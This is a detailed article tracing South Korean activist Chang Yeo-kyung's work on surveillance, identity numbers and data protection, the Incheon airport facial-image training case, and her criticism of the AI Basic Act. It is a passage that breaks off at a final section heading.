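# Chang Yeo-kyung: from Jinbonet activist to the Institute for Digital Rights

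## Campaigns against state surveillance at Jinbonet, 1998 to 2017

Chang Yeo-kyung (장여경, in some sources Jang Yeo-kyung or Yeo-Kyeong Chang) is a South Korean activist for digital rights, which are human rights applied to information technology, chiefly privacy, free expression and control over personal data. She worked at the Korean Progressive Network Jinbonet from its founding in 1998 and now directs a research organisation, the Institute for Digital Rights. She is a public critic of South Korea's new AI law, and she came to AI policy after two decades of disputes over wiretaps, identity numbers and censorship. When the Heinrich Böll Stiftung, a German political foundation, interviewed her about AI in June 2026, she began her answer by talking about floppy disks from 1990.

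That year Yoon Seok-yang, a private in the Defense Security Command, a military intelligence unit, revealed files on floppy disks showing that the military was watching civilians. According to Chang in the Heinrich Böll Stiftung's *AI Governance and Information Rights*, the exposure led to the first Korean lawsuit to claim damages from the state for using personal data to monitor people, even without physical intrusion or bodily harm. In 1998 the Supreme Court recognised that citizens have rights over their personal information (case 96Da42789, 24 July 1998).

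In 2003 the National Human Rights Commission of Korea (국가인권위원회), an independent state body that investigates and issues recommendations, reviewed a government plan to move school records from each school's own server into 16 regional databases. The Commission read the constitution as protecting people from exposure and also giving them an active right to control information about themselves. It cited the 1998 ruling in objecting to the pooling of pupils' names, photographs and registration numbers, and advised the education ministry to keep academic, admissions and health records out of the system. It later reprinted its reasoning in *정보인권 결정례집* (2020), a collection of its decisions on information rights.

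Jinbonet opened in the same year as the Supreme Court's ruling, but it grew directly out of the labour movement. Oh Byoung-il of Jinbonet told the Association for Progressive Communications (APC), an international network that Jinbonet joined in 2001, that a general strike in 1997 had shown activists how useful computer networks could be for organising across borders. Participants at a labour media conference in Seoul that year set up Jinbonet, which launched in 1998. According to APC, Oh worried that the state and large companies could easily use the networks they had built for censorship, so Jinbonet ran its own. On Jinbonet's twentieth anniversary, APC reported that it had supplied web hosting, email, blogs and mailing lists to hundreds of civil society groups and trade unions. It is now called Digital Justice Network.

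Chang was responsible for technology policy at Jinbonet, which meant working with other movements and with outside experts. "I myself was not a technician," she told Namita Aavriti in a 2018 interview for the website GenderIT. She had come from campaigns against internet censorship and a proposed electronic identity card. She says the successful campaigns she led at Jinbonet included constitutional suits against government censorship, the national ID number system and communications surveillance. She gives no case numbers, so Jinbonet's part has to be traced case by case, and the evidence is much better for surveillance than for the other two.

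### Informational self-determination

Most of these disputes depend on the right to informational self-determination, which is a person's right to decide how others collect and use data about them. The Korean constitution does not mention it. Courts derive it from the provisions on human dignity and the pursuit of happiness (Article 10), private life (Article 17) and the privacy of communications (Article 18), according to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 17.12.2021 pursuant to Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (2021), which allowed personal data to move from the EU to Korea without further authorisation. The Commission cites a Constitutional Court ruling of 26 May 2005 (99Hun-Ma513), in which the Court recognised the right but ruled against complainants who had objected to giving fingerprints for the national identity card.

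A complainant can persuade the Court that a surveillance law affects the right and still lose, because Article 37(2) allows the state to restrict the right by law where national security, public order or public welfare requires, so long as its essence remains intact. The Court asks whether the aim is legitimate, whether the means serve it, whether a milder measure would do, and whether the public gain outweighs the private loss. Jeon (2018), in *개인정보자기결정권의 헌법상 근거와 보호영역*, a study of the right's basis and scope, criticises the Court for repeatedly widening the right without arguing in any detail for its constitutional basis or defining the boundary between it and other rights.

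The Personal Information Protection Act of 29 March 2011 turned the principle into duties for public institutions and companies. It covers any information that identifies a living person, either directly or when easily combined with other information. Article 3 requires whoever processes such data to state the purpose and collect only the minimum needed for it. Article 15 allows collection with consent, among other grounds, and lets public institutions collect what they unavoidably need for their legal duties. Chang credits the Act to the demands of Korean civil society, but it did little to restrain the police. Jinbonet complained in 2014 that data protection law granted intelligence and investigation agencies many exceptions, which is why its surveillance campaigns went to the Constitutional Court and relied on other statutes.

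### Censorship and real names

The best-documented censorship dispute of the period was over anonymity. Korean law required the operators of internet boards with more than 100,000 daily users to verify the identity of people who posted. The Human Rights Commission issued an opinion on identity checks for board users in November 2009, and in September 2010 it recommended changes to the state's system for reviewing online content. The Constitutional Court struck down the identity rule for general boards in 2012. In 2022, however, it voted five to four to uphold a real-name requirement on boards run by public institutions, according to Choi's *Constitutional Court Rules 5:4 Constitutional Validity of Real-Name System*.

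APC describes online content regulation as one of Jinbonet's ongoing fields of work. That is not enough evidence to credit the organisation with the 2012 ruling, and Chang's mention of a successful suit against censorship could refer to a different case. The link to the rest of Jinbonet's work is clearer. Telecommunications companies in Korea verify customers' identities before activating a phone line or even an online game account, so a location or an internet address usually leads investigators to a named person.

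### Resident registration numbers

Every South Korean citizen has a resident registration number, which local authorities assign under the Resident Registration Act. The number works as a common key across public and private databases, and until 2016 the Act had no procedure for replacing a leaked number. In May 2014 the Human Rights Commission recommended reforming the whole system.

On 23 December 2015, the Constitutional Court ruled against the blanket ban on changing resident registration numbers in 2013Hun-Ba68 and a joined case. According to a Korean study of the ruling, *주민등록법 제7조 헌법불합치결정과 개정 법률에 관한 연구*, the judges accepted that the number system had a legitimate aim and was a suitable means to it. But they found that the ban took no account of the harm that leaks and misuse can cause. They also found that a less restrictive rule was available and that the loss to individuals was at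 least as great as the public benefit.

The Court issued what Korean lawyers call a nonconformity decision, which finds a law unconstitutional but keeps it in force until a deadline so that the legislature can replace it. Lee (2015) wrote in *Resident registration number change should be allowed* that the judges wanted to avoid the confusion of a sudden change, and they gave the National Assembly until the end of 2017. In May 2016 the Assembly passed an amendment under which a special committee decides on requests for a new number.

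The result matches Chang's description of a successful suit against the number system, though in her interview she does not identify the case or say who brought it. The success was narrow, because the state still gives everyone a number. Seven months before this result, the Constitutional Court of Korea had again upheld the requirement that applicants for an identity card give all ten fingerprints, in its *Case on Putting Ten Fingerprints on Application for Issuance of Resident Registration* (2015). The complainants had just turned 17, the age at which the card is issued.

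### Communications surveillance before the courts ruled

Jinbonet opposed wider communications surveillance well before the petitions that reached the Court in the 2010s. In 2007 a parliamentary committee approved a bill that would have required mobile operators, credit card firms and transit companies to keep customer records for up to a year and give them to investigators on request. According to APC, Jinbonet strongly opposed the bill, and human rights groups more broadly objected that it treated everyone as a potential criminal.

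Jinbonet made its case most fully in its 2014 report, *Communications surveillance in South Korea*. The report is evidence of what Jinbonet knew and argued, but it names no individual author, so there is no ground for crediting the text to Chang. It starts from the point that Korean law treated different kinds of communications data very differently. The figures below are for 2013.

| What investigators obtained | Approval needed | Later notice to the person | Volume in 2013 |
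|---|---|---|---|
| Content in real time, by wiretap or packet inspection | Court approval, except for 36 hours in an emergency | Yes, since 2001 | 6,032 requests |
| Metadata: times, internet addresses, phone locations | Court permission where "necessary" for an investigation | Yes, since 2005 | 16,114,668 records |
| Subscriber identity: name, address, registration number | None | None | 9,574,659 disclosures |

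Protection was weakest for metadata, where the numbers ran into the millions. Investigators needed a judge's permission to obtain it, but the judge had almost no standard to test a request against, because any investigation could meet the condition of necessity. The Human Rights Commission also observed that courts gave broad permission and that investigators used it to track phones in real time.

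To track a phone, a mobile company texted a police officer every 10 minutes with the location of the base station that was picking up its signal. For an internet account, the provider told the officer whenever the target logged in. When lawmakers first regulated metadata in 2002, they had in mind records of past communications, which companies already kept for billing. Police then began to ask for future locations, and the companies complied, partly because the law was unclear. Jinbonet argued that this broke the rule of minimum collection, because companies did not need a running log of a customer's location for their own business and created it only because the police asked.

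Two labour disputes led to legal challenges against phone surveillance. In the first, a woman spent more than 150 days on top of a 35-metre crane to protest against mass layoffs, and thousands of supporters travelled to the site on chartered buses. Police and prosecutors tracked the phones of the organisers and their families for months, and human rights groups petitioned the Constitutional Court in 2012. The second began on 9 December 2013, when railway workers went on strike against privatisation. Police obtained the phone records of union members and their relatives, including schoolchildren, and tracked their phones. They also obtained the names of 300 to 400 people who had spoken to the strikers by phone, and questioned them about their relationship with the strikers. Railway workers and rights groups including Jinbonet filed a petition in May 2014.

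Base-station data raised a different problem because the police began without a suspect. They asked a phone company for every number that a mast had picked up near a demonstration, and one mast in a crowded district could yield more than 10,000. In 2010 investigators received 38,706,986 such records, 98 per cent of all the metadata they obtained that year. By 2013 the total had fallen to 15.2 million, but this was still about 95 per cent of the metadata. In 2012 a journalist who had covered an opposition party event was found in one of these searches. Jinbonet and the journalist took the matter to the Constitutional Court together, and Jinbonet's role is clearer in this petition than in the others.

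The National Intelligence Service specialised in packet inspection. Data crosses the internet in small packets, and an agency that copies the packets on a line can reassemble all the traffic, including email and web browsing. Jinbonet and other groups exposed the practice at a press conference, and they petitioned the Court after the agency used it again in a national security investigation in 2011. The agency replied that it had no other way to read foreign services such as Gmail, whose operators it could not approach as it did Korean ones. The agency made 5,927 of the 6,032 interception requests in 2013. These figures came from the telecommunications companies, so they exclude anything the agency intercepted with its own equipment.

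Jinbonet divided the 9.57 million disclosures of subscriber data in 2013 by the days of the year to get 26,232 people a day, and said the disclosures equalled about 19 per cent of the population. The 19 per cent figure treats every disclosure as a different person. But a complainant in a later case learned that one prosecutors' office had received his data three times within about four months (Constitutional Court of Korea, 2022), so the number of people affected was surely lower. The count of disclosures is more reliable because it comes from government statistics, and the totals Jinbonet printed for 2011 agree closely with those that the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 later submitted to the Court.

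In July 2014, after the revelations about mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency, Jinbonet and three other Korean groups sued Google to find out whether it had passed on their users' data. In April 2023 the Supreme Court held that Google could not refuse to answer simply because American law required secrecy. The parties later settled, and Google agreed to answer Korean users' requests individually and to publish clearer privacy information in Korean. Oh, by then Jinbonet's president, acknowledged to APC that Google had not confirmed whether US agencies had received the plaintiffs' data.

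### The rulings of 2018 and 2022

All the constitutional petitions in the 2014 report were pending when it appeared, and they were still pending in early 2018, when Chang complained of the delay. Chang had by then left Jinbonet for the institute and a seat on the state data protection commission. The first decisions came on 28 June 2018 in 2012Hun-Ma191 and the cases joined to it, which concerned location tracking, and in 2012Hun-Ma538, which concerned base-station data. Korean case numbers begin with the year of filing, so both numbers are consistent with the petitions that Jinbonet dates to 2012.

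The Court found the law nonconforming in both. According to a Korean law journal article, *「통신비밀보호법」상 통신사실 확인자료 제공관련 조항들에 대한 헌법적 검토* (2019), the judges thought the phrase "necessary for investigation" was clear enough, because they read it to mean that the data must be likely to help prove a crime. They objected that this condition alone did not limit disclosure enough.

The Constitutional Court of Korea then ruled on packet inspection on 30 August, in *Case on the Interception of Internet Lines* (2018) (2016Hun-Ma263). The intelligence service had intercepted an internet line six times between October 2013 and April 2015 while investigating someone under the National Security Act. The line was in the name of the complainant, who was not the suspect. These interceptions began after the 2011 petition that Jinbonet described, so this was a separate case, though both challenged the same practice.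 The Court accepted that a judge had approved each interception, but it found no control afterwards over the mass of unrelated material that packet inspection collects.

On the same day, the Constitutional Court of Korea ruled on another of Jinbonet's grievances, the state's DNA database, which had included DNA from striking workers along with other offenders since 2010. In *Case on the Procedure for the Issuance of a Warrant* (2018), the Court held that people whose DNA the state wanted must have some way to be heard or to appeal.

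These were gains, but none of the surveillance rulings banned a technique. They directed the legislature to write better rules. In July 2019 the Human Rights Commission urged the National Assembly to require a specific criminal allegation or a link to the case at hand, and to limit the crimes and the people for which investigators could seek location and base-station data. The Commission later reported that the Assembly had amended the law without following that advice. The changes took effect in December 2019. Packet inspection also remained legal, and the statute now has an article on how agencies must manage what they collect with it.

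The campaign over subscriber data took longest. Freedom House's *South Korea* mentions reports in 2016 that agencies had repeatedly obtained telecommunications data on labour activists who were not under investigation. The reports kept attention on the issue, and that year complainants filed case 2016Hun-Ma388. The case followed a campaign by the Korean group Open Net that helped people ask their phone companies about disclosures. ARTICLE 19 credits several civil society organisations with the case but does not mention Jinbonet, so on present evidence it should be attributed to the wider movement.

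On 21 July 2022, the Constitutional Court of Korea agreed that the disclosures restricted the right to informational self-determination, but found the restriction proportionate. It also held that the constitutional requirement of a warrant did not apply, because the requests were voluntary in the sense that a company faced no legal penalty for refusing one. The complainants won only on due process, because nobody told users afterwards and they had no chance to object. The Court gave the legislature until the end of 2023 to provide for notice. Its reasoning about voluntariness is weak, because the person whose name and registration number are handed over has agreed to nothing, and the company that may refuse has little at stake. In January 2023 the Human Rights Commission asked the government to go further than the Court and require a judge's approval for each request, Asia Economy reported.

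## From activist to data protection commissioner and AI researcher, 2015 to 2022

By 2015, Jinbonet's petitions on phone tracking and base-station searches had waited three years for a ruling, and each dealt with one practice under one statute. National digital policy was meanwhile expanding and becoming more specialised. In the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *AI Governance and Information Rights. (Part 1)* (2026), Chang recalls that many activists no longer thought separate campaigns could keep up. Activists set up the Institute for Digital Rights (정보인권연구소) in 2015 with support from Jinbonet and other civil society groups. The non-profit does research, develops policy proposals and runs public lectures and training.

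Chang later took over as the institute's executive director. In early 2018, when the institute was at least two years old, she told Aavriti that she had recently left Jinbonet for the post. Jinbonet and the institute continued to file complaints together.

### A seat on the data protection commission

Chang changed jobs at about the time a new government took office in 2017, after mass candlelight protests had led to the impeachment of President Park Geun-hye. The new government appointed her to the Personal Information Protection Commission, the state body that oversees the use of personal data. She was a non-standing member, so she could keep her post at the institute. She told Aavriti that it was very unusual for an activist and a woman to get such a seat. The law, as published on the Cyber Policy Portal, does allow for members recommended by privacy or consumer groups, as well as members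 recommended by trade associations of data-processing companies.

Korea was debating constitutional amendments, and Chang wanted them to guarantee basic information rights, including privacy. Courts had derived the right to informational self-determination from more general articles, so an explicit clause would have strengthened complainants' cases. She also wanted limits on surveillance by the police and the intelligence service. By her account, the police were collecting 24 million number plate records a day from roadside cameras and running them through a recognition system without any legal basis. She was also worried that companies were pressing for looser data protection rules and that there were official requests to sell them National Health Insurance data.

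The commission she had joined could do little about any of this. It deliberated on privacy policy, but it had no power to investigate or punish anyone and no control over its own budget or staff. Chang called strengthening the commission one of the most urgent tasks and hoped the National Assembly would soon pass one of several bills to do so. The commission's weakness was at issue in a dispute over data transfers from Europe. The Korea Communications Commission, which then handled data protection on the internet, was asking the European Commission for a "partial" decision covering only online data. The data protection commission objected that Korea should first strengthen its main regulator and then apply for a full decision.

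The exact dates of Chang's term are uncertain. She was appointed after the change of government in 2017 and before the interview in early 2018. Members served for three years and could serve one more term. On 5 August 2020 a reorganised commission started work with seven non-standing members. Kim (2020), in *Gaebowi Appoints 7 Non-Standing Members... Completes Committee Formation*, names all seven, and Chang is not among them. She had therefore left by that day, which would fit a single term.

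The reorganisation included much of what she had asked for. The National Assembly had amended three data laws in January 2020, though the official history of the *Personal Information Protection Act* dates that law's amendment to 4 February. When the changes took effect in August, the commission became a ministerial-level agency under the prime minister, with authority over its own organisation, staff and budget, and took over data protection work from the interior ministry, the Korea Communications Commission and the financial regulator. It soon had the power to investigate and to fine, and it used both powers against the Justice Ministry in the airport case. The European Commission approved data transfers to Korea in December 2021, sixteen months after the reform took effect.

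There is little basis for crediting this reform to Chang personally. Bills to strengthen the commission were already before the Assembly when she gave the interview, and she was one part-time member of a body that could only advise. The same package of laws strengthened the commission and, on the same day, weakened the rule on consent by allowing the use of pseudonymised data without it. Pseudonymised data is personal data altered so that it is hard to tell whom it describes. Jeong reported in *Choi Young-ae, Human Rights Commissioner, "Concerns Over Personal Data Misuse"* that Choi, who chaired the Human Rights Commission, thought the Assembly had not discussed the effect on rights enough. Choi warned that resident registration numbers could help someone identify people by combining several pseudonymised datasets.

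### The chatbot complaint and the human rights guidelines

Civil society groups had opposed the new rule on consent, and they raised the issue again in one of the institute's early AI cases. On 3 February 2021 five organisations, including the institute and Jinbonet, asked the Human Rights Commission to investigate Iruda, a Korean AI chatbot that had caused several controversies, including leaks of personal information. The others were a committee of the lawyers' association Minbyun, the public interest law centre of the watchdog group People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy, and a coalition campaigning for an anti-discrimination law. Lee's *Preventing the Abuse of Artificial Intelligence Technology* quotes the joint text. The text is evidence of the institute's position, but it does not show what Chang herself wrote or said.

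The groups wanted compensation for the chatbot's victims, but most of their requests went well beyond one product. They complained that the 2020 laws had opened personal data to commercial use while no rule at all covered AI or automated decisions. They asked the Human Rights Commission to recommend:

- impact assessments and audits of AI systems;
- an equality law that could deal with discrimination by AI;
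- a right for people to refuse profiling and automated decisions;
- revised rules on consent and pseudonymised data, with a way to seek a remedy;
- guidelines for companies that use AI.

The Human Rights Commission can put a state body's authority behind a policy, but it cannot order a company or a ministry to do any of this. In 2022 it released human rights guidelines for AI. Chang says in the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *AI Governance and Information Rights. (Part 2)* that the institute did research and took part when the Commission drew up its policy recommendations, and that the EU's draft AI law was an important reference. She does not connect the guidelines to the Iruda complaint or say which passages came from the institute.

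Chang says the institute worked to bring the "human rights-based approach" into Korean debates about AI. This approach to regulation starts from the people whose rights a system may affect, sets out the duties of those who build and use the system, and requires a way for people to get an explanation or a remedy. According to Chang, the main alternative at the time was self-regulation under voluntary principles that industry had led in drafting. A company that breaks a voluntary principle owes nothing to the person it has harmed. Chang says the institute's interest in the rights-based approach came from the demands of civil society organisations in the debate over the EU law and from a series of United Nations documents on AI and human rights.

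She says many Korean engineers and companies then believed that nobody could meaningfully regulate AI, or that deep learning was by nature impossible to explain. The second claim has some basis. A deep learning system learns patterns from large amounts of data, and its developers do not write the rules it uses to sort people, so they cannot simply read out its reasons. But the human rights-based approach places its duties on people and organisations, not on the software.

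Chang gives the example of a recruitment system that assigns an applicant a "level 2 rating". Neither the employer nor the applicant knows how the system arrived at the rating, but the employer still uses it to decide. If the applicant has a right to an explanation, the employer must give one even when the software is hard to explain, and an employer who cannot do so has a reason not to use the system for hiring. The approach does not settle how much explanation is enough, so an employer could meet a weak version of the duty by listing the data used for the rating. Chang complains that the AI Basic Act, which later adopted parts of the approach, also left the procedure unclear.

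### Face recognition at the airport

In October 2021, between the Iruda complaint and the guidelines, a much larger case came to light. The Justice Ministry, which runs immigration control, and the Ministry of Science and ICT had agreed in April 2019 to develop an "AI identification and tracking system" by 2022. Hankyoreh's *S. Korean government provided 170M facial images obtained in immigration process* (2021) explains that the existing automated gates make a one-to-one comparison, checking whether the person at the gate matches the passport photograph. The new system would make a one-to-many comparison, searching the ministry's database to identify a person whose face was picked up by a camera in the immigration area.

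Passengers could then pass without a passport scan. The ministries also wanted to detect threats in advance, so the companies were training the system to track people's locations and pick out anyone behaving "unusually". The Justice Ministry installed 88 cameras around the immigration area of Incheon airport in 2020, and the plan called for data from 400 cameras over the whole project.

To train the software, the Justice Ministry gave the science ministry travellers' facial images, along with their nationality, gender and age, and the science ministry passed them to private companies. About 120 million of the images showed foreigners. The companies used 100 million of these to train their systems and 20 million to test them. Another 57.6 million showed South Koreans who had signed up for the automated gates. Most accounts put the total at "roughly 170 million". *Insights from the Incheon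 Airport Case in South Korea* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2025) refers to more than 170 million individuals, but the Justice Ministry's figures count images. In 2018 the ministry held over 200 million photographs of about 90 million foreigners, so many people must have been in the set more than once.

The government had mentioned the project in a press release in June 2019 without disclosing how it would collect the data or who would develop the system. Hankyoreh published the details on 21 October 2021, after the ministries sent documents to Park Joo-min, a member of the National Assembly. Chang told the newspaper that it was hard to find a precedent in any country for giving companies real immigration data to develop AI without notice or consent, and called this "a shocking incident."

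On the same day, the justice minister, Park Beom-kye, told a parliamentary committee that he had only just learned of the project. He promised to minimize the use of the data but said he could not cancel the project because it rested on an agreement with another ministry, according to Hankyoreh's *'I first learned of it today'* (2021). Jinbonet and Minbyun announced plans for a class action, and Biometric Update's *Rights groups demand halt to South Korea facial recognition surveillance project* (2021) reported the groups' demand that the project stop. The use of the images for training ended that December, two months after the minister had said he could not cancel the project. Chang says that civil society halted it through sustained criticism. The Constitutional Court later gave much the same explanation but also mentioned the media. The lawmaker who obtained the documents surely deserves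 some credit too.

#### Outsourcing or giving data away

The ministries never denied that companies had trained AI on the images. According to the legal newspaper 한국법률일보 (2022), they said they had outsourced a task. Korean data protection law treats an agency that gives personal data to a third party (Article 17) differently from one that hires a contractor to process data on its behalf (Article 26). The ministries argued that the companies were contractors working on immigration screening, the purpose for which the state had collected the images, and that they needed no separate consent.

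To tell the two apart, the Supreme Court mainly considers whether the company has an interest of its own in the data, beyond its payment for the work. It also considers who really uses the data and how closely the agency supervises the company.

Chang attacked the defence on this point on 27 January 2022, outside the Board of Audit and Inspection, the state auditor. The institute, Jinbonet, Minbyun and People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy were there to file a joint request for an audit. In a speech reported by 손 (2022), she said that more than ten companies had used the data to improve their own products and that many had obtained patents. The ministry could not name one company as its contractor, because several were developing systems side by side and it would choose one at the end. The others would keep their improved products without winning a contract, and she asked what kind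 of outsourcing that was. She held the science ministry most responsible, because she thought the real purpose was to make the Korean AI industry more competitive by supplying it with public data, and that the immigration system was a pretext.

The data protection commission investigated from December 2021 to April 2022 and largely sided with the ministries. According to Lee and colleagues, it reasoned that a photograph of a face is ordinary personal data, but the features that software extracts from it to recognise someone are "sensitive" data. An agency may process sensitive data only if the person consents or another statute requires or permits it. No traveller had consented, so the commission relied on the Immigration Act, which provides for the collection of biometric data at the border. The Act also aims at safe border control and allows automated inspection, so the commission counted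 training a border control system as part of the original purpose. It then found that the companies were contractors with no independent interest. The ministry was fined one million won, or about 700 US dollars, for its only punishable fault, which was failing to tell the public what it had outsourced and to whom.

The finding about the companies' interest is the hardest to accept. The Supreme Court's test depends on whether a company gains something other than payment for its work, and a company that loses the competition but keeps a patent and better software has done so. The statutory basis is also open to doubt, at least for citizens. The commission read the Immigration Act as covering both nationals and foreigners, but Hankyoreh had reported that the Act did not let the ministry collect facial images of South Koreans during screening, and that the ministry had taken theirs from the voluntary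 gate service. The result was awkward for Chang. She had argued for a commission with the power to investigate and punish, and when it used that power on the largest case her institute had brought to it, it mostly found for the government.

#### Why the complainants could not prove their case

The groups tried several other routes, including mediation of personal data disputes and two constitutional complaints. All of these required complainants to be victims, which here meant showing that their own faces were in the training data. Chang's side spent three months on requests under the data protection and freedom of information laws. They obtained totals and learned that the records covered more than a decade of border crossings up to October 2021, but the state refused to confirm whether any particular person was included.

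The companies had used more than half of the ministry's photographs of foreigners, so a frequent visitor to Korea was probably in the set. But this did not prove that a particular complainant's data had been used, and only the government could confirm whether it had been. Travellers also could not look up which companies to ask, because of the failure for which the commission had fined the ministry. Chang concludes more generally that the ordinary rule that plaintiffs must prove their own harm does not work when the defendant controls the records. This is also why she thinks whistleblowers are so important in disputes over technology.

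On 26 February 2026 the Constitutional Court unanimously dismissed both complaints, the first of which dated from December 2021, without considering whether the project had violated anyone's rights. Asia Economy's *Constitutional Court Dismisses Petition Over Providing Immigration Biometric Data* reports that the judges saw nothing left to protect, because the use of the images for training had ended in December 2021 and the images had been destroyed in March 2022. The justice minister had told the judges that there were no plans for a similar project, and they found no concrete risk of a repeat.

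Chang takes this as a sign that the judiciary itself has fallen for the belief that technology solves problems and drives growth. The Court's stated reasons do not support that reading, and a German case suggests a more ordinary explanation, which is that courts in both countries were applying a common rule against deciding disputes that have ended. After the protests at the 2017 G20 summit, Lee and colleagues write, the Hamburg data protection authority ordered the city's police to delete a face recognition database. The police won in the first court. The appeal court then declared the dispute over because the database was already gone, and did not rule on whether the police had needed a more specific law.

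The rule suits cases where stopping the conduct undoes the harm, and it is less clear that this happened at the airport. Deleting photographs does not remove what software has already learned from them. Asia Economy reports that 24 companies received the data. Chang says the participating firms hold intellectual property from the project and have boasted of exporting the technology to the United States.

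## Criticism of the AI Basic Act, 2023 to 2026

The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, while the complaints about the airport images were still before the Constitutional Court. According to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, the Act took effect on 22 January 2026 together with its enforcement decree, the government regulation that sets out the details. Much of the Act promotes the AI industry. It imposes duties on "AI business operators", meaning those who develop AI or use someone else's AI to offer a product or service.

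Operators must tell users in advance when a product runs on generative or high-impact AI, and must label generated content. They must also assess and reduce the risks of any system whose training took more than a set amount of computing. High-impact AI covers systems that can seriously affect life, safety or basic rights in certain areas. The English translation in CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025) lists health care, medical devices, hiring, loans and the assessment of pupils among these areas. Operators of high-impact AI must manage its risks, plan how to explain its results, protect users, arrange human oversight and keep records.

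Chang gave her fullest criticism on 5 January 2026, in an interview for the Korean Journal of Health Equity, Kim Seong-yi's *'영향받는 자'의 권리* (2026) ("The rights of the affected person"). The Act was due to take effect 17 days later, so she was judging the draft decree. Later evidence is needed to tell whether her objections still hold for the final rules.

### How the Assembly made the law

A subcommittee of the previous Assembly had approved an AI bill in February 2023 that included the principle "permit first, regulate later", under which companies could release AI products freely before the state stepped in. That August the Human Rights Commission recommended removing the principle and adding human rights impact assessments. The Ministry of Science and ICT, which led the drafting, agreed to drop the clause, but the bill lapsed in May 2024. This history comes from Chang, Lee and colleagues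 (2025), in *Research on AI Policy and Issues in key Areas in South Korea*, a joint report by Jinbonet and the institute. Chang is one of its five authors, and the chapters are not individually credited.

The next Assembly merged 19 bills into one after a single committee hearing and two subcommittee meetings. Kyoungjin Choi notes in *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI* that the bill passed with support from both parties during the crisis over President Yoon Suk-yeol's declaration of martial law and his impeachment. Civil society groups had written their own bill, but it reached the Assembly only as a petition, on 3 December 2024.

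Chang suspects that lobbyists were behind the 19 bills. She says the bills differed by only a clause or two, as if industry had prepared a plan B and a plan C, and that she had seen the same pattern with an insurance bill. However, Yang (2025), in *한국 인공지능기본법의 내용과 사회보장제도 내 한계*, a study of the Act and social security, sorts the bills into some that mainly promoted industry, some that mainly protected rights and several that mixed the two. Some may still have been near copies of each other, but Chang offers no evidence of who wrote the bills.

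Accounts also differ on how much influence activists had. Chang says civil society could not match the lobbying power on the other side. *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026), a law review article on the Act, attributes Korea's initial decision to follow the EU's model to the political clout of activist organisations and the ministry's interest in extending its authority over AI. The two accounts are compatible if activists influenced the wording of the Act and the ministry then controlled how it worked in practice.

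### What a rejected job applicant can demand

Chang's chief objection is that the law does not hold organisations responsible when they use AI on people. In her example, a global company such as IBM or Microsoft develops a general-purpose system, a Korean company such as KT adapts it for the local market, and a hospital buys the result. Under the ministry's rules, she says, responsibility extends no further than KT. The hospital is merely a "user" of the technology, and the patient has no claim against it even after a serious misdiagnosis.

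Her other example is hiring. Chang says a public institution that was asked why it had rejected an applicant answered only that it had bought its screening tool from another company, which had given the applicant a B.

Hiring is on the Act's list of high-impact uses, so the hiring tool is high-impact AI and the company that sells it is an operator. The company must give advance notice to the tool's user, which is the employer rather than the applicant. It must also have a plan for explaining the tool's results and main criteria, as far as is technically possible. On the ministry's reading, the employer has no duty to the applicant under the Act. The applicant is an "affected person", and Article 3 provides for such people to receive a clear and meaningful explanation within technically and reasonably feasible limits. But Article 3 is a statement of principle, and the Act does not specify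 whom the applicant should ask or how.

The applicant can complain to the science ministry. According to the Business Software Alliance (2025), an industry group whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, the ministry can use its investigative power only for breaches of certain articles, which include the operator's duties under Article 34 but not the promise in Article 3. So the ministry could ask the seller whether it had a plan for explanations, but it could not use this power to make the employer give an explanation. If the seller had broken its duties, the ministry could order it to correct the breach. A seller that ignored the order would risk a fine of up to 30 million won, according to Venture Square's *The Basic AI Act*. Fines are on hold, however, because the government promised a grace period of at least a year, as reported in Asia Business Daily's *Users Utilizing AI-Generated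 Images and Videos Are Not Subject to Regulation*.

The applicant has one possible claim on the employer outside the Act. Under Article 37-2 of the Personal Information Protection Act, people can refuse a fully automated decision that significantly affects their rights, or demand an explanation of it. An employer can avoid this by having a manager look at the B before sending the rejection.

Chang blames the ministry's subordinate rules for exempting hospitals, which is more accurate than blaming the Act itself. Under the Act, a hospital that reads scans with AI could arguably count as offering a service that uses AI, which would make it an operator. Park reads the Act as originally designed to protect affected persons from both developers and deployers, the organisations that put AI to use. The ministry's rules then changed this into protection for "users", including deployers, against their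 suppliers. Park was writing after the rules took effect, so Chang's main objection to the draft still applied to the final decree. Park is also an unlikely ally for Chang, because he thinks that general AI laws on the European model tend to overregulate.

Industry groups criticized the same part of the draft. One clause treated a deployer as having met its duties if the developer had already taken some or all of the main measures and the deployer had not significantly changed the system. The Business Software Alliance objected that only the deployer knows the conditions in which people use a system, so a developer cannot provide human oversight for the deployer. CCIA (2025), a trade association of technology companies, asked the ministry to separate the duties of developers and deployers, and to keep the word "user" for whoever finally receives the service. These groups represent companies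 that sell AI, which benefit if their customers take on more of the duties, but their description of the problem matches Chang's.

Chang says EU law differs most on this point, because it makes deployers explain themselves and keep records. She is right about hiring, since Article 86 of the EU's AI Act lets people demand an explanation from the deployer when a decision based on certain high-risk systems, including recruitment tools, seriously affects them. Her hospital example is weaker, because diagnostic software usually counts as high-risk as a medical device, and Article 86 does not cover systems that are high-risk only for that reason. Since she spoke, as White & Case note, the EU has also amended its Act through a 2026 package called the Digital Omnibus, which postponed the main duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest.

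### The affected person

Chang still counts the term "affected person" as a gain. Damages law relies on the idea of a victim, who has to prove that someone caused the harm. In the airport case, the complainants could not find out whether their faces were in the data. The term "affected person" covers anyone on whom an organisation uses a system, injured or not, so duties can begin before anything goes wrong. Chang says these people should know that AI is being used on them, hear the reasons for its results, and be able to object and to refuse. She admits that nobody has worked out how one person's refusal would work in a system that handles a whole population.

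The Act defines "affected persons" and mentions them in its principles, but gives them no specific protection. In June 2026 Chang told the Heinrich Böll Stiftung that the definition and the impact assessment were missing from the original draft and were added through the human rights-based approach. Chang and colleagues list other improvements on the government's bill, including a right for affected persons to file complaints, powers for the ministry to investigate, and the inclusion of pupil assessment in the high-impact list.

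On 30 December 2025, the Assembly passed an amendment that gave a say in AI policy to "AI-vulnerable groups", meaning people who have difficulty using AI products. According to the law firm Shin & Kim's note *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026), the ministry proposed in May 2026 to include job seekers, who could then receive help with the cost of AI services. This treats job seekers as people who lack access to AI, whereas Chang is concerned about employers using AI to judge them.

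### Rights over data, algorithms and long-term effects

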